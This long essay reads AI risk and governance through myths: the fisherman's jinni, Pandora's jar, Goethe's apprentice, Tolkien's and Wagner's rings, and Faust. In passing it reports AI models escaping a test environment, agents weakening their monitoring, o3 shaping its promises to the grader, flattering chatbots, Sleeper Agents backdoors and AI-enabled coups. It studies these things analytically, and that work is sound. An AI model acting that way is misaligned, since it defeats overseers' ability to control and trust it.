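Hivemind's *The Story of the Fisherman* reproduces Edward Lane's nineteenth-century translation of a tale from the *Arabian Nights*. A poor fisherman pulls up a brass bottle stopped with lead. He thinks the brass is worth ten gold pieces, but the bottle is heavy, so he cuts away the lead to see what is inside. Smoke pours out and gathers into a giant jinni that King Solomon had shut in the bottle 1,800 years earlier for rebelling. The jinni says it will kill the fisherman but lets him choose how.

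It explains why. For the first hundred years it swore to make its rescuer rich. For the next hundred it promised all the treasures of the earth, and for four hundred more it offered three wishes. Nobody came, and in a rage it vowed to kill whoever freed it.

The fisherman saves himself by pretending not to believe that such a huge creature ever fitted into the bottle. The jinni turns back into smoke and goes inside to prove it. The fisherman claps the stopper on, and Solomon's seal still holds. The jinni offers him rewards for opening the bottle again, but he calls it a liar.

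The idiom about the genie being out of the bottle leaves out the half of the plot in which the fisherman tricks the jinni back inside a few minutes later. This proves nothing about AI, but it does show that he succeeded because there was only one jinni, it was standing in front of him, he could fool it, and he still had a container that worked.

None of this is true of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An agent loose in a company's network comes closer, because there may be only one of it and the company's engineers can cancel its passwords and cut its connections. They lose the fisherman's advantage if it has copied itself to a computer they do not control.

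The tale also shows only one way containment can fail. The jinni could not break the seal in 1,800 years, and it got out only because somebody who did not know what was in the bottle opened it for a few gold pieces. The comparison fits a company that releases a model without finding out what it can do, but not OpenAI's model in July 2026, which left its test environment without anyone letting it out. The jinni's growing anger also has no parallel, because a model stored on a disk does not get angrier over time.

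The fisherman eventually lets the jinni out again, but this time he first makes it swear by the name of God not to harm him. It keeps its word and shows him a lake of coloured fish that makes his fortune. The second release is safe because the jinni fears the name it has sworn by. An AI system can also make a promise, but nothing comparable makes it keep one. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, late in its training, kept or broke its promise largely according to what it believed the grader rewarded. Anyone deciding whether to let a system out of its test environment needs evidence of how it behaves, because its promises are not very reliable.

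### What stayed in the jar

In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, Pandora lifts the lid from a great jar and scatters sickness and toil among people who had lived without them. Nobody recovers them or tries to, so the Greek text supports the modern idiom of opening Pandora's box on this point. But the idiom leaves out that the lid goes back on with hope still inside, "under the rim of the great jar".

*Can interpretations of the Pandora myth tell us something about ourselves?* (Oxford University Press, 2021) traces Pandora's box to Erasmus of Rotterdam, who retold the myth in Latin in 1508 and accidentally turned Hesiod's *pithos*, a storage jar five or six feet tall, into a *pyxis*, a box. Pandora can hardly have carried such a jar with her, and Hesiod never says where it came from or why she opened it. Her curiosity is a later guess, since Hesiod's verb could mean that she planned the harm or only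 that she caused it.

Readers have long puzzled over the hope left in the jar. The evils trouble people because they escaped, so hope ought to be out of reach as long as it stays inside. The same article cites a Greek fable, told by Babrius, in which this part makes better sense. The jar in the fable holds good things, which fly off to the gods when someone opens it, and only hope stays behind for human beings. Hesiod seems to have combined a jar that keeps evils away from people with one that stores good things for them. Prospect's *Is Pandora's box really the origin of all evil?* adds that some scholars would translate the Greek word, *elpis*, as the much less comforting "expectation".

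In Hesiod's story, the plagues that have left Pandora's jar can't be put back, but the lid still keeps in whatever remains. The idiom "opening Pandora's box" merges these two facts. Hesiod was not recommending late action, though, since what remains in the jar is Hope rather than another plague.

### From "it is out" to "nothing can be done"

People often use the genie or Pandora's box to argue that restricting AI is a waste of time. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

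1. Someone has released it.
2. Nobody can undo a release.
3. So there is no point in holding back now.

The second premise is true of open-weight models but mostly false of a model that people can use only through its developer's own service. Even then, rivals may have trained their own models on its answers, and the developer cannot withdraw those models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

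"Calling back" can mean more than one thing, as American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models shows. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) gives the examples of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees criticizing this use compare the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Congress's intelligence committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Years later, Congress had to pay billions of dollars to remove it.

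The comparison with Huawei is useful but slightly flawed. Engineers could find a Huawei mast and take it down, but a model is a file, and the committees found that much of its use is hard to track. Still, a government can get a model out of use without deleting every copy. If Congress banned a model, a company like DoorDash would presumably stop running it even though the file remained on the internet, while a criminal gang would not. Being unable to recall a model therefore matters most when the danger comes from people who ignore the law, such as someone using it to break into computers, and much less when it comes from ordinary businesses depending on a foreign supplier.

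The larger fault in the argument is that "it" changes meaning, from a particular released model in the first premise to AI in general in the conclusion. AI in general includes models that nobody has built yet, and these are still in the jar. To build one, a company needs enormous numbers of advanced chips, the money to pay for them, and permission to put up data centres and, in many countries, to import the chips. Governments can refuse the permission and restrict the chips. In November 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), but complained that China had exploited such gaps for years. So controls on chips leak, and it is too early to tell how well this one works. They must have some effect, though,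 or nobody would need to close the loopholes in them.

People have restrained other technologies after releasing them. The clearest case is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Industry had put millions of tonnes into the air by the time governments agreed to phase them out in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Nobody could recall them, and some last for about a century, so both premises of the genie argument were true of CFCs. Its conclusion was still false, because countries stopped making nearly all of them and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

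Nuclear weapons are a harder case, and people said much the same about them as they now say about AI. In a 1954 letter quoted by the Jewish Museum Berlin, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli called physics "a sort of golem" because it had produced the atomic bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Knowledge of how a bomb works spread widely, but the uranium and plutonium remained hard to make and fairly easy to track, much as advanced chips are now.

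Biologists have shown restraint, but not uniformly. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create babies with edited genes. A court sent him to prison, and other laboratories did not rush to follow.

AI differs from all of these in ways that make restraint harder. Manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs, and hardly anyone stood to make a fortune from cloning people. AI companies expect very large profits, and many governments think their security depends on keeping up. Chips also improve, so many more companies will later be able to afford to train a model that only a few can afford to train this year. Controls would probably delay AI rather than stop it for good. A delay is still worthwhile if people use it to make the systems safer, a possibility that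 the saying about the genie excludes.

Someone who believes that restraint is futile could answer that the real problem is competition, because if one company or country holds back, another will go ahead. That may well be right, but it is a different argument. It doesn't depend on anything having been released, so it would have been equally strong or weak before the first model existed. It also has different remedies, such as agreements between rivals and ways of checking that they keep them. Saying that the genie is out makes a disputed claim about what competitors will do sound like a fact about whether a released technology can be recalled.

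The second premise even tells against the conclusion, since a release that nobody can undo calls for more care beforehand.

### Waiting for the sorcerer

In Goethe's ballad, the old sorcerer can call everything back. His apprentice shouts that he cannot get rid of the spirits he has summoned, and the sorcerer comes home and sends the broom back to its corner with a few words. In Lucian's older version, the magician turns the water-carriers back into wood but then vanishes without a word. His pupil Eucrates still doesn't know how to stop an enchanted pestle and has nobody to ask.

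People who quote the apprentice's cry when discussing AI usually stop before the sorcerer arrives, which makes the poem about a power beyond anyone's control. The full poem is about a beginner using an expert's tools, and its moral is to leave magic to the experts. That moral applies only if an expert has mastered the magic, and nobody has yet mastered AI. The companies that build the most powerful models are more like advanced apprentices, because they know a great deal about the models but cannot yet make them reliably do what people want.

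The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a similar complaint in *Nexus* (2024). He compares the ballad with the Greek myth of Phaethon, who loses control of the sun's chariot until Zeus strikes him down. Harari writes that both stories warn people not to call up powers they can't control, but that their only advice for anyone who already has is to wait for a god or a sorcerer, who won't come. He also objects that both stories blame one person's flaws. Human power comes from large numbers of people working together, he argues, so we should look for both the fault and the remedy in the organisations through which they do it.

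Harari is right that nobody has the word that stops everything, but people can stop a good deal without it. A cloud company can close a customer's account, a court can order a firm to withdraw a product, and a technician can pull out a cable. They can do this without understanding the system as the sorcerer understands his broom, but they have to notice that something is wrong. Problems with AI can be less obvious than the apprentice's flood. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to reveal what they were doing.

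His point about organisations applies well to the tales of the apprentice and Phaethon, each of which is about one rash person. Thousands of employees build a modern AI system, with money from investors and chips from suppliers, and if one employee has doubts and leaves, the work goes on. The tales are therefore a poor guide to why companies press ahead.

It fits the golem less well. Gurley reads the early golem tales as a community's worry about one person with too much authority, which is already a concern about institutions. In the oldest story, Rava builds an artificial man, and Zeira, who had no part in the work, examines him and has the standing to return him to dust, which he does. This roughly describes independent oversight, and the overseer doesn't have to be a sorcerer, only a colleague who can say no. Zeira had an easy case, though, because Rava chose to send the man to him. An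 outside examiner today depends on a company choosing to do the same, unless the law requires it.

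## Power that corrupts whoever holds it

In the Talmud, Zeira has the power to turn an artificial man back into dust, and nobody asks what that power might do to Zeira. Stories about magic rings show how power can corrupt the person who holds it. People who apply these stories to AI focus on the machine's owner rather than the machine, and they usually have the heads of a few companies in mind.

The idea that a ring corrupts its owner has at least three meanings. They come from Plato's *The Republic* and J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* (1954–55), and each meaning points to a different remedy.

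| Claim | Where it comes from | What it would mean for AI | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impunity reveals what people are like | Gyges in Plato | Someone uses AI to do wrong because nobody can trace it to them | Records and inspections |
| Power changes good people | Gandalf in Tolkien, if he had taken the ring | A well-meaning leader begins to override everybody else | Limits on how much power anyone has |
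| The object has a will of its own | Tolkien's ring, which serves its maker | An AI system works for someone other than its user | Testing the system, or not using it |

### From Gyges to Gandalf

An earthquake opens a chasm where the shepherd Gyges is grazing his flock. He climbs down and takes a gold ring from a corpse inside a hollow bronze horse. When he turns the ring's setting towards his palm, he becomes invisible. He gets himself sent to the king's court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

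In Plato's dialogue, Glaucon tells this story to support a theory of justice that he wants Socrates to refute. The theory is that people would most like to wrong others without punishment and most dread being wronged with no means of revenge, so they settle on laws as a compromise. Glaucon imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and predicts that both would soon be stealing and killing as they pleased. In his account, the rings remove the fear of getting caught, which was all that made the two behave differently, and leave the men themselves unchanged. Plato doesn't endorse this view, and near the end of the dialogue Socrates says that people should act justly whether or not they have the ring of Gyges.

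Tolkien's ring also makes its wearer invisible, but the Dark Lord Sauron made it to dominate others. He lost it, and it has passed to Frodo, a hobbit from a quiet farming country. A council decides that Frodo should destroy it in the volcano where Sauron forged it.

Boromir, a captain whose city has held Sauron off for years, asks the council why nobody will consider using the ring against Sauron, who made it. Later he tells Frodo that true-hearted men will not be corrupted, and that his people want only the strength to defend themselves. When Frodo still refuses to give him the ring, he tries to take it by force. The wish for power ruins him even though he never gets the ring.

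The wizard Gandalf turns the ring down when Frodo offers it, because he knows his wish to help the weak would make him want it. Frodo also offers it to Galadriel, an elf queen, and his servant Sam urges her to take it and put things right. She replies that it would begin that way but would not stop there. Frodo carries the ring to the volcano but claims it for himself at the edge. The quest succeeds only because Gollum, a previous owner, bites the ring off Frodo's hand and falls into the fire with it.

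In his *Letter to Eileen Elgar, September 1963*, published by the Tolkien Estate, Tolkien argued that nobody could have resisted at that moment after months of torment and hunger. He thought Frodo no more to blame than if a falling rock had crushed him. But not everyone in the book succumbs to the ring. Sam wears it for a while and gives it back, and Frodo's older cousin Bilbo gives it up after sixty years, with some bullying from Gandalf. It has no effect on Tom Bombadil, an odd woodland figure who has no wish to rule anything.

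In the same letter, Tolkien wrote that if Gandalf had taken the ring and beaten Sauron with it, he "would have been far worse than Sauron", because he would have gone on ordering everything for his subjects' good. He would have kept his great wisdom but become self-righteous. According to Tolkien Gateway, a fan-written encyclopedia, he would have ended by making good itself detestable. His subjects would also have found it harder than Sauron's to see that their ruler was their enemy.

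Tolkien Gateway's *Letter 181* summarizes how Tolkien thought a wizard might go wrong. The wizard grows impatient, then wants to force others towards his own good ends, and finally uses any means to get his way. Saruman, a wizard, falls like this. Someone may go through all these stages without feeling that he is falling. Tolkien also said that if Frodo had become ring-lord, his commands would for a long time have had to seem good to him.

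In his *Letter to Milton Waldman, publisher, 1951*, Tolkien wrote that the desire for power is a desire to make the will "more quickly effective", and that it leads to "the Machine (or Magic)". By this he meant using external devices instead of a person's own inner powers. An AI agent that acts at once on whatever its owner says is a machine in this sense. Much of the delay it removes comes from working through other people, and someone who has to hire staff, persuade a committee and wait for a lawyer hears many objections on the way.

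Popular comparisons with AI tend to add the claim that the ring has a will of its own. Salomons (2026), in *one ring*, passes on a theory that the ring is AI, since it flatters its bearer while secretly serving a darker master. The blog compares this to chatbots that call every idea brilliant and to the companies behind them, whose motives users can't see. The idea that the ring whispers to its bearer comes more from the films than from the book. Chatbots can learn to flatter from training that rewards pleasing the user, even if nobody intends it. A closer counterpart to the hidden master is a model that somebody has deliberately trained to serve one person while appearing to serve another.

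### Wagner's curse

Tolkien's ring has a predecessor in Richard Wagner's opera cycle *The Ring of the Nibelung*, though Tolkien did not like to acknowledge it. Asia Times' *The Ring and the remnants of the West* (2003) finds extensive parallels between the two works and reports Tolkien's retort that "both rings are round". The music critic Alex Ross also traced the all-powerful ring to Wagner in a 2003 *New Yorker* essay. The old Norse sources have a cursed ring, but it gives its owner no power to rule.

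In Wagner's Ring cycle, the dwarf Alberich can make the ring only by giving up love. The god Wotan steals it, and Alberich curses it so that whoever owns it will live in fear while everyone else longs for it. Wotan hands it to two giants as payment for building his castle, and one promptly kills the other for it. The harm comes from rivalry and starts as soon as two people want the ring, without anyone having to wear it for years and slowly change.

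Stories that warn against power can be popular with powerful people. The critic Michiko Kakutani wondered why Silicon Valley's elite loves Tolkien, who had a horror of technology and power politics. In *Wagner, Tolkien, and the Tech Bros*, the political theorist Corey Robin responded that her question puzzled him, since Wagner had the same horror. Palantir and Anduril, two companies that sell technology to armies, take their names from *The Lord of the Rings*. Knowing the story evidently doesn't put people off acquiring power, although its admirers may believe, as Boromir did, that they are arming the right side.

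### Musk, Altman and the ring

In April 2025 Chris Anderson, the head of TED, showed a picture of Tolkien's ring on the screen while interviewing Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Elon Musk, who had founded OpenAI with Altman and others and by then ran a rival AI company, had claimed that the ring had corrupted Altman. Anderson remarked that one could say the same of Musk. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI*, Altman asked for an example of something he had done.

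Anderson pointed to OpenAI's move from a non-profit to a for-profit model, but said he didn't think money was Altman's motive. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman at TED 2025* gives the company's value at the time as $300 billion. When Anderson asked what so much power felt like, Altman said it felt "shockingly the same as before" and that people can get used to anything step by step.

That answer can't settle the matter because, on Tolkien's account, someone changed by power would give the same answer as someone who wasn't. Altman's request for examples was a better test because it concerned conduct, which other people can check.

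Elon Musk and his co-founders started OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what might happen if Google alone controlled advanced AI. Within two years, two of them were afraid that Musk would gain such control himself. When the founders discussed a new structure for OpenAI in 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that it could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human intelligence.

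Altman himself used the image of the ring in April 2026, after someone threw an incendiary device at his house. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes his blog post, in which he wrote that AGI "makes people do crazy things". He said the ring was "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself. This is closer to Wagner than to Tolkien, because the harm comes from the contest for ownership. The reading is also convenient for OpenAI, which is trying to build AGI and would be forging the ring if AGI were the ring. But the distinction between a technology and sole control of it is sound. Altman proposed sharing the power through democratic institutions and by giving individuals more of it. PC Gamer asked why, in that case, an unelected executive should be a stakeholder.

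For some people who study the risks of AI, the equivalent of the ring is a single project that reaches AGI far ahead of everyone else. They worry that the project's leaders would stop depending on other people, and they think that depending on others is a large part of what keeps most of us decent. They don't think the technology itself is evil. Even if the leaders behaved well, everyone else would live at their mercy. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes this point about slavery when he argues that a slave with a kind master is still a slave.

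### No one should hold it

Written out, the argument that people draw from the ring has two premises:

1. Decisive power, enough to override all opposition, corrupts anyone who holds it.
2. Advanced AI will give decisive power to whoever controls it.
3. So no one should control advanced AI.

The argument also needs an unstated assumption, that a corrupted holder would be worse than the alternative. Boromir objects to that assumption because he expects the alternative to be conquest by Sauron. AI companies reason like him when they say that if they stop, somebody less careful will go ahead. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told employees about three proposals the industry has discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Whether that plan is safe depends on which firm carries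 it out and what that firm does next.

People who accept the argument still disagree about what to do. Tolkien's answer was to destroy the ring, and for AI the equivalent is to ban the most advanced systems or never build them. He showed that destroying the ring also meant losing good things. The elves use three rings of their own to heal and preserve, and when the One Ring melts, those rings lose their power and Galadriel's country begins to fade. A ban on advanced AI would similarly deprive people of whatever medicines and discoveries it would have brought.

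Altman's answer is to spread the power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) presents power held by a few as one possible future, and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls a future in which many people share it safer. In August 2026, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that Altman was worried about control ending up in too few hands. Tolkien's ring can't be shared this way. When Saruman proposes that he and Gandalf use it together, Gandalf tells him that "only one hand at a time can wield the One". Millions of people can use the same AI model at once, so anyone reasoning from the ring would miss the option of spreading the power.

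A company can let very many people use AI and still keep nearly all the power that the ring stands for. A person with a chatbot account can use a model but has no say in what its developer trains the next one to do, or in who gets to use that model before its release. Publishing the model's parameters gives away much more control, but it gives criminals the same control as everyone else.

The remaining answer is to trust people who don't want the power. Elsewhere in Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that a city is best governed when its rulers are the least eager to rule. But someone who believes that decisive power corrupts everyone can't consistently trust reluctant people with it. Frodo is deeply reluctant, yet he claims the ring in the end. Gandalf and Galadriel refuse the ring, but their refusal is little evidence of how they would have used it.

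Leaders of AI companies have shown some reluctance. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that on 30 November Altman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" the same day and said that his company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic gives something up by waiting, so the delay is better evidence of restraint than a speech. But neither man is refusing the power itself, as a character in a story might refuse a corrupting ring. Altman also wrote in a company blog post that day that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, and Anthropic can lift its delay because it imposed the delay on itself.

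### Does power corrupt anyone who has it?

The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power "tends to corrupt", but people quoting him often shorten this to "power corrupts". Psychologists have since tried to measure the tendency.

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues published one of the closest tests of Tolkien's claim in 2015. They made some participants leaders and let them divide real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could pay themselves more by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders chose such options more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from. The second experiment, with 240 participants, measured leaders' honesty and followed them over repeated decisions. The more honest leaders behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

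Other results have been less reliable. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to recall having power over someone, or someone having power over them, and then to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Of those who recalled having power, 33 per cent drew the E so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The researchers took this as evidence that power makes people worse at seeing other people's points of view. Ten years later, a group of laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 3,000 people and did not find the effect.

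Evidence also suggests that power brings out traits people already have. Serena Chen and colleagues (2001) seated students in either a professor's chair or the visitor's chair, then let them divide tedious exercises with a partner. Students who generally paid attention to other people's needs took on more of the work when they had the professor's chair, while students who thought of relationships as an exchange of favours left more of it to their partner.

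Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) had 102 students take points from a shared pot that would run out if everybody was greedy. Among students who had first written about a time when they had power, those who cared little about being moral took about 7.5 points each, while those who cared a lot took about 5.5. Among students who had written about an ordinary day, the two groups took similar amounts.

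These studies suggest that power makes people act more freely on what they already want, and that in some settings it also makes decent people worse. They support the claim that power tends to corrupt much better than the claim that it corrupts anyone who holds it. But participants had power for an hour or less, over strangers and for small sums. Researchers can't test the more important case by giving someone control of a country for ten years. People who lead companies or states are also not a random sample, since many wanted power enough to compete for it.

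AI might also affect conduct by helping people avoid the feeling of doing wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report ten die rolls, from one US cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple computer program report for them, which they instructed by writing a rule for each number, picking a set of examples for it to learn from, or turning a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 597 and 801 people, and got nearly the same results.

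| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them in person | 95% |
| Wrote rules for the program | about 75% |
| Chose examples for it to learn from | about 50% |
| Set its goal with the dial | about 15% |

More people cheated when they could give the program vaguer instructions. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has put a lie in writing, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell themselves that the program chose the method. Unlike Gyges's ring, which hid him from other people, the dial partly hid the cheating from the person who had asked for it.

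This comes close to Glaucon's experiment with the two rings, but it doesn't fully support him, since about one person in seven stayed honest even with the dial. However, nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating, because everyone got the same ten rolls, which were worth 35 cents out of a possible 60. Only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a slight nudge made someone a partial cheat. Those who reported in person also saw the roll on a computer screen, which tends to keep people more honest than throwing a die in private.

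The experiment measures the effect of deniability, not power, and the effect varied with the form of delegation. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as they would for a chatbot, about a quarter said they had asked for cheating. They asked a machine for no more cheating than they asked of a human assistant. In a second task, declaring income for tax, they asked the machine for slightly more cheating.

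The premise that decisive power corrupts anyone who holds it is therefore too strong, but a weaker one is enough for the argument. Suppose that only one holder in ten would abuse such power, that nobody can tell in advance which one, and that the abuse would be permanent. If the power passes through five holders whose characters are unrelated, the chance that all five are safe is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. That leaves a 41 per cent chance of a permanent disaster, even though most holders would have behaved well.

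### Would AI give anyone decisive power?

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. When a group of Soviet officials tried to take power in August 1991, they sent troops to Moscow, but commanders refused to storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed in three days. Tolkien's ring removes this obstacle by letting its master command other wills.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that if AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group could seize power without persuading many people to help. They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others rely on. Or a few people could have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan a takeover or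 design weapons.

Köbis and colleagues provide some evidence on the first of these. They gave people's written instructions to four language models and to human assistants, who were paid to follow them. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, the humans complied in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases. The models complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die task and about 60 per cent in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance the most, and a general reminder about fairness reduced it much less.

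The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and cheating on a die roll is very different from firing on a crowd. Developers also train models much harder to refuse violence than to refuse petty fraud. But the study does show that refusal in a machine is a design choice. A soldier may refuse because of conscience, fear or family ties to people in the crowd, whereas a model refuses if somebody has trained it to, and whoever controls the training could train it not to.

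Secret loyalty is the nearest thing in AI to a ring that answers to its maker. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gave models a hidden habit of this general kind, training them to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the habit, and one form of it taught the models to hide the habit better. The researchers created the habit on purpose, so the result isn't evidence that anyone has done this to a model in public use. But it does mean that a government buying an AI system for its army can't rely on the system's good behaviour in tests.

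The third route requires one group to be far ahead of the others. Developers have their newest models before anyone else. Landymore reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, which implies that it used to start sooner. A lead of weeks or months would matter much more if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader could use its models to get further ahead. But so far several companies have stayed fairly close together. A model is also useless without data centres and electricity, which are on some government's territory, and a government that feels threatened can send the police.

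The second premise is unproven as stated. There is better support for the weaker claim that AI reduces the number of people whose cooperation is needed to seize power. That claim also changes whom to worry about, because a head of government who already commands an army and a police force is closer to seizing power than the head of a software company. People who argue about whether the ring has corrupted Altman or Musk may be focusing on company heads when heads of government are the greater concern.

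### Boards, staff and a second ring

The ring in the story has one wearer, whose wishes take effect directly. At an AI company, the board, investors, employees, suppliers or regulators may be able to block a decision. The story doesn't address whether such checks work in practice.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days to a mostly new board. A law firm later reviewed the affair and concluded his conduct had not required his removal. Critics see a failed check, because the board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive but could not keep him out. Others could say the employees were acting as a check on the board. On either view, the outcome depended on employees who could leave, and a company whose AI systems did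 most of the research would have far fewer of them.

Davidson and colleagues mostly propose institutional remedies. They want developers and governments to agree on rules against using AI to seize power, outside experts to examine models for secret loyalties, and several bodies to have access to the strongest systems so that no single body has them to itself. These remedies would make no sense for a magic ring, which a council can only hide, use or destroy. Someone who thinks of AI as the ring may therefore focus on the character of whoever is in charge and neglect the question of who can overrule that person.

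Tolkien's heroes can also end the danger by destroying one object. No such object exists for AI, since the methods are in published papers and thousands of people know how to apply them. In the foreword to the second edition of The Lord of the Rings, Tolkien outlined a story that fits AI better. He denied that the book was an allegory of the Second World War and described how the plot would have gone if it had been. Sauron's enemies would have seized the ring and used it against him. Saruman, unable to get the ring, would have found in Sauron's country what his research was missing, and would soon have made a great ring of his own.

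## Bargains with the devil

Faust agrees in writing to give up his soul, whereas Tolkien's ring-bearers never agree to what the ring does to them. In a Faustian bargain, strictly defined, a person knowingly signs an agreement to receive a benefit now and later give up something the other party wants. Because a mortgage also fits this description, the definition must add that the thing given up is something a person ought not to sell.

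People who call AI a Faustian bargain often mean only that there is a catch. It helps to consider the parts of the bargain separately, because AI matches some of them much better than others.

### How the contract ends

The first book about Faust was an anonymous German chapbook, a cheap popular book, published in 1587. Its Faust is a scholar who wants to know more than his studies can teach him. He signs a contract in his own blood that gives him a spirit's service for twenty-four years and then lets the devil take him, body and soul. When the time is up, his students find his brains stuck to the wall and his body on a dung heap outside. Christopher Marlowe's play *Doctor Faustus*, written within a few years of the chapbook, keeps the contract and the damnation.

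In Marlowe's play, the devil Mephistopheles warns Faustus that hell is the loss of God and begs him to stop asking. Faustus signs anyway, then spends much of the twenty-four years the contract gives him on practical jokes. Near the end, an old man almost persuades him to repent, but Faustus confirms the contract in blood a second time. The devil would hardly have needed a second signature if the first had settled the matter, so the contract is less final than the phrase "Faustian bargain" implies.

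Goethe, who worked on his *Faust* from 1771 until 1832, turned the sale of Faust's soul into a bet. Mephistopheles wins it only if Faust is ever so content that he asks a moment to stay. Faust more or less says the words as an old man and falls dead, but angels carry off his soul, singing that they can save anyone who keeps striving. Huxiu's *AI时代的浮士德及其另类悲剧* (2026), a Chinese essay on Faust in the age of AI, describes this as God breaking the contract because Faust's motives were noble. The essay compares it with AI governance, in which a few people rewrite the rules for a greater good and the public has no part in the verdict.

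A much older folktale ends better for the human. A blacksmith sells his soul to the devil (in some countries to Death or a jinni) for the power to weld any materials. He then sticks the devil to something immovable, such as a tree, and keeps his soul.

Graça da Silva and Tehrani (2016), in *Comparative phylogenetic analyses uncover the ancient roots of Indo-European folktales*, estimated the age of this tale with methods biologists use to reconstruct the ancestry of species. They took 275 tales of magic from a standard catalogue and noted which of 50 peoples told each one. All 50 speak Indo-European languages, a family that stretches from Scandinavia to India. They then compared the tales with a family tree of the languages. If peoples with closely related languages share a tale more often than chance would explain, they may have inherited it from common ancestors.

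A hundred tales showed that pattern. But peoples with related languages are often neighbours and might have borrowed each other's stories, so the researchers also measured the effect of living within 1,000 kilometres of each other. Inheritance mattered more than borrowing for 76 tales. For each of these, they worked back through the tree and estimated at every fork how likely the ancestral people were to have already told the tale.

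Four tales seemed more likely than not to go back to the speakers of Proto-Indo-European, the language at the root of the tree. A further analysis, which allowed for doubts about both the shape of the tree and how readily peoples gain and lose tales, supported only the tale of the smith, with a probability of 87 per cent. The tale's date is inferred from the age of the language. One leading theory places its speakers on the steppes north of the Black Sea 5,000 to 6,000 years ago. They already worked metal, as a story about a smith requires.

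The 87 per cent figure depends on the model being right, and the root is the least certain part of the language tree. The method also can't recover what the earliest tellers thought the story meant. Still, if the dating is correct, one of the oldest stories we can trace is about cheating the devil and getting away with it, so nobody can cite the tradition's age in support of the warning.

The smith trades his soul to the devil for a new power, then wins by using that power against him. AI developers hope for something similar when they use AI models to test and monitor other models. The smith, however, uses his power before he has to give up his soul, and against an opponent who does not expect it.

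### Weinberg's offer

The physicist Alvin Weinberg brought Faust into technology policy in 1972, when he was director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. "We nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain with society", he wrote in *Science* (quoted in the nuclear engineer Nick Touran's notes on Weinberg's autobiography). Society would get almost inexhaustible energy from breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they burn. In return, it would need institutions that guarded the reactors and their waste with unusual care and survived for an unusually long time.

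Weinberg's phrase "Faustian bargain" puts society in Faust's place and the nuclear scientists making the offer in the devil's. He was recommending the bargain, but he admitted that the phrase made him unpopular in the nuclear industry. The industry's critics came to regard him as a sort of in-house conscience.

Weinberg later worked out the terms of the bargain in *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*. He started from an official estimate that a reactor had one chance in 20,000 of melting down in any year. A company with a single reactor could accept that risk, but a world with 10,000 breeder reactors would have, on average, one meltdown every two years. Besides better engineering, he wanted the reactors on a small number of remote, guarded sites, with highly trained staff and some guarantee that a bankrupt owner would not abandon its reactors.

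Weinberg (1978), in *Beyond the Technological Fix*, pointed to the Netherlands, where people have maintained the dikes for about a thousand years, as an example of a lasting institution. He conceded that nobody can promise that an institution will last, and recalled that Hitler's thousand-year Reich had collapsed in about a decade. Goethe's Faust also ends up building dikes. As he dies, he imagines free people living behind them and rushing out together to close every breach, while Mephistopheles mutters that the sea will destroy it all in the end.

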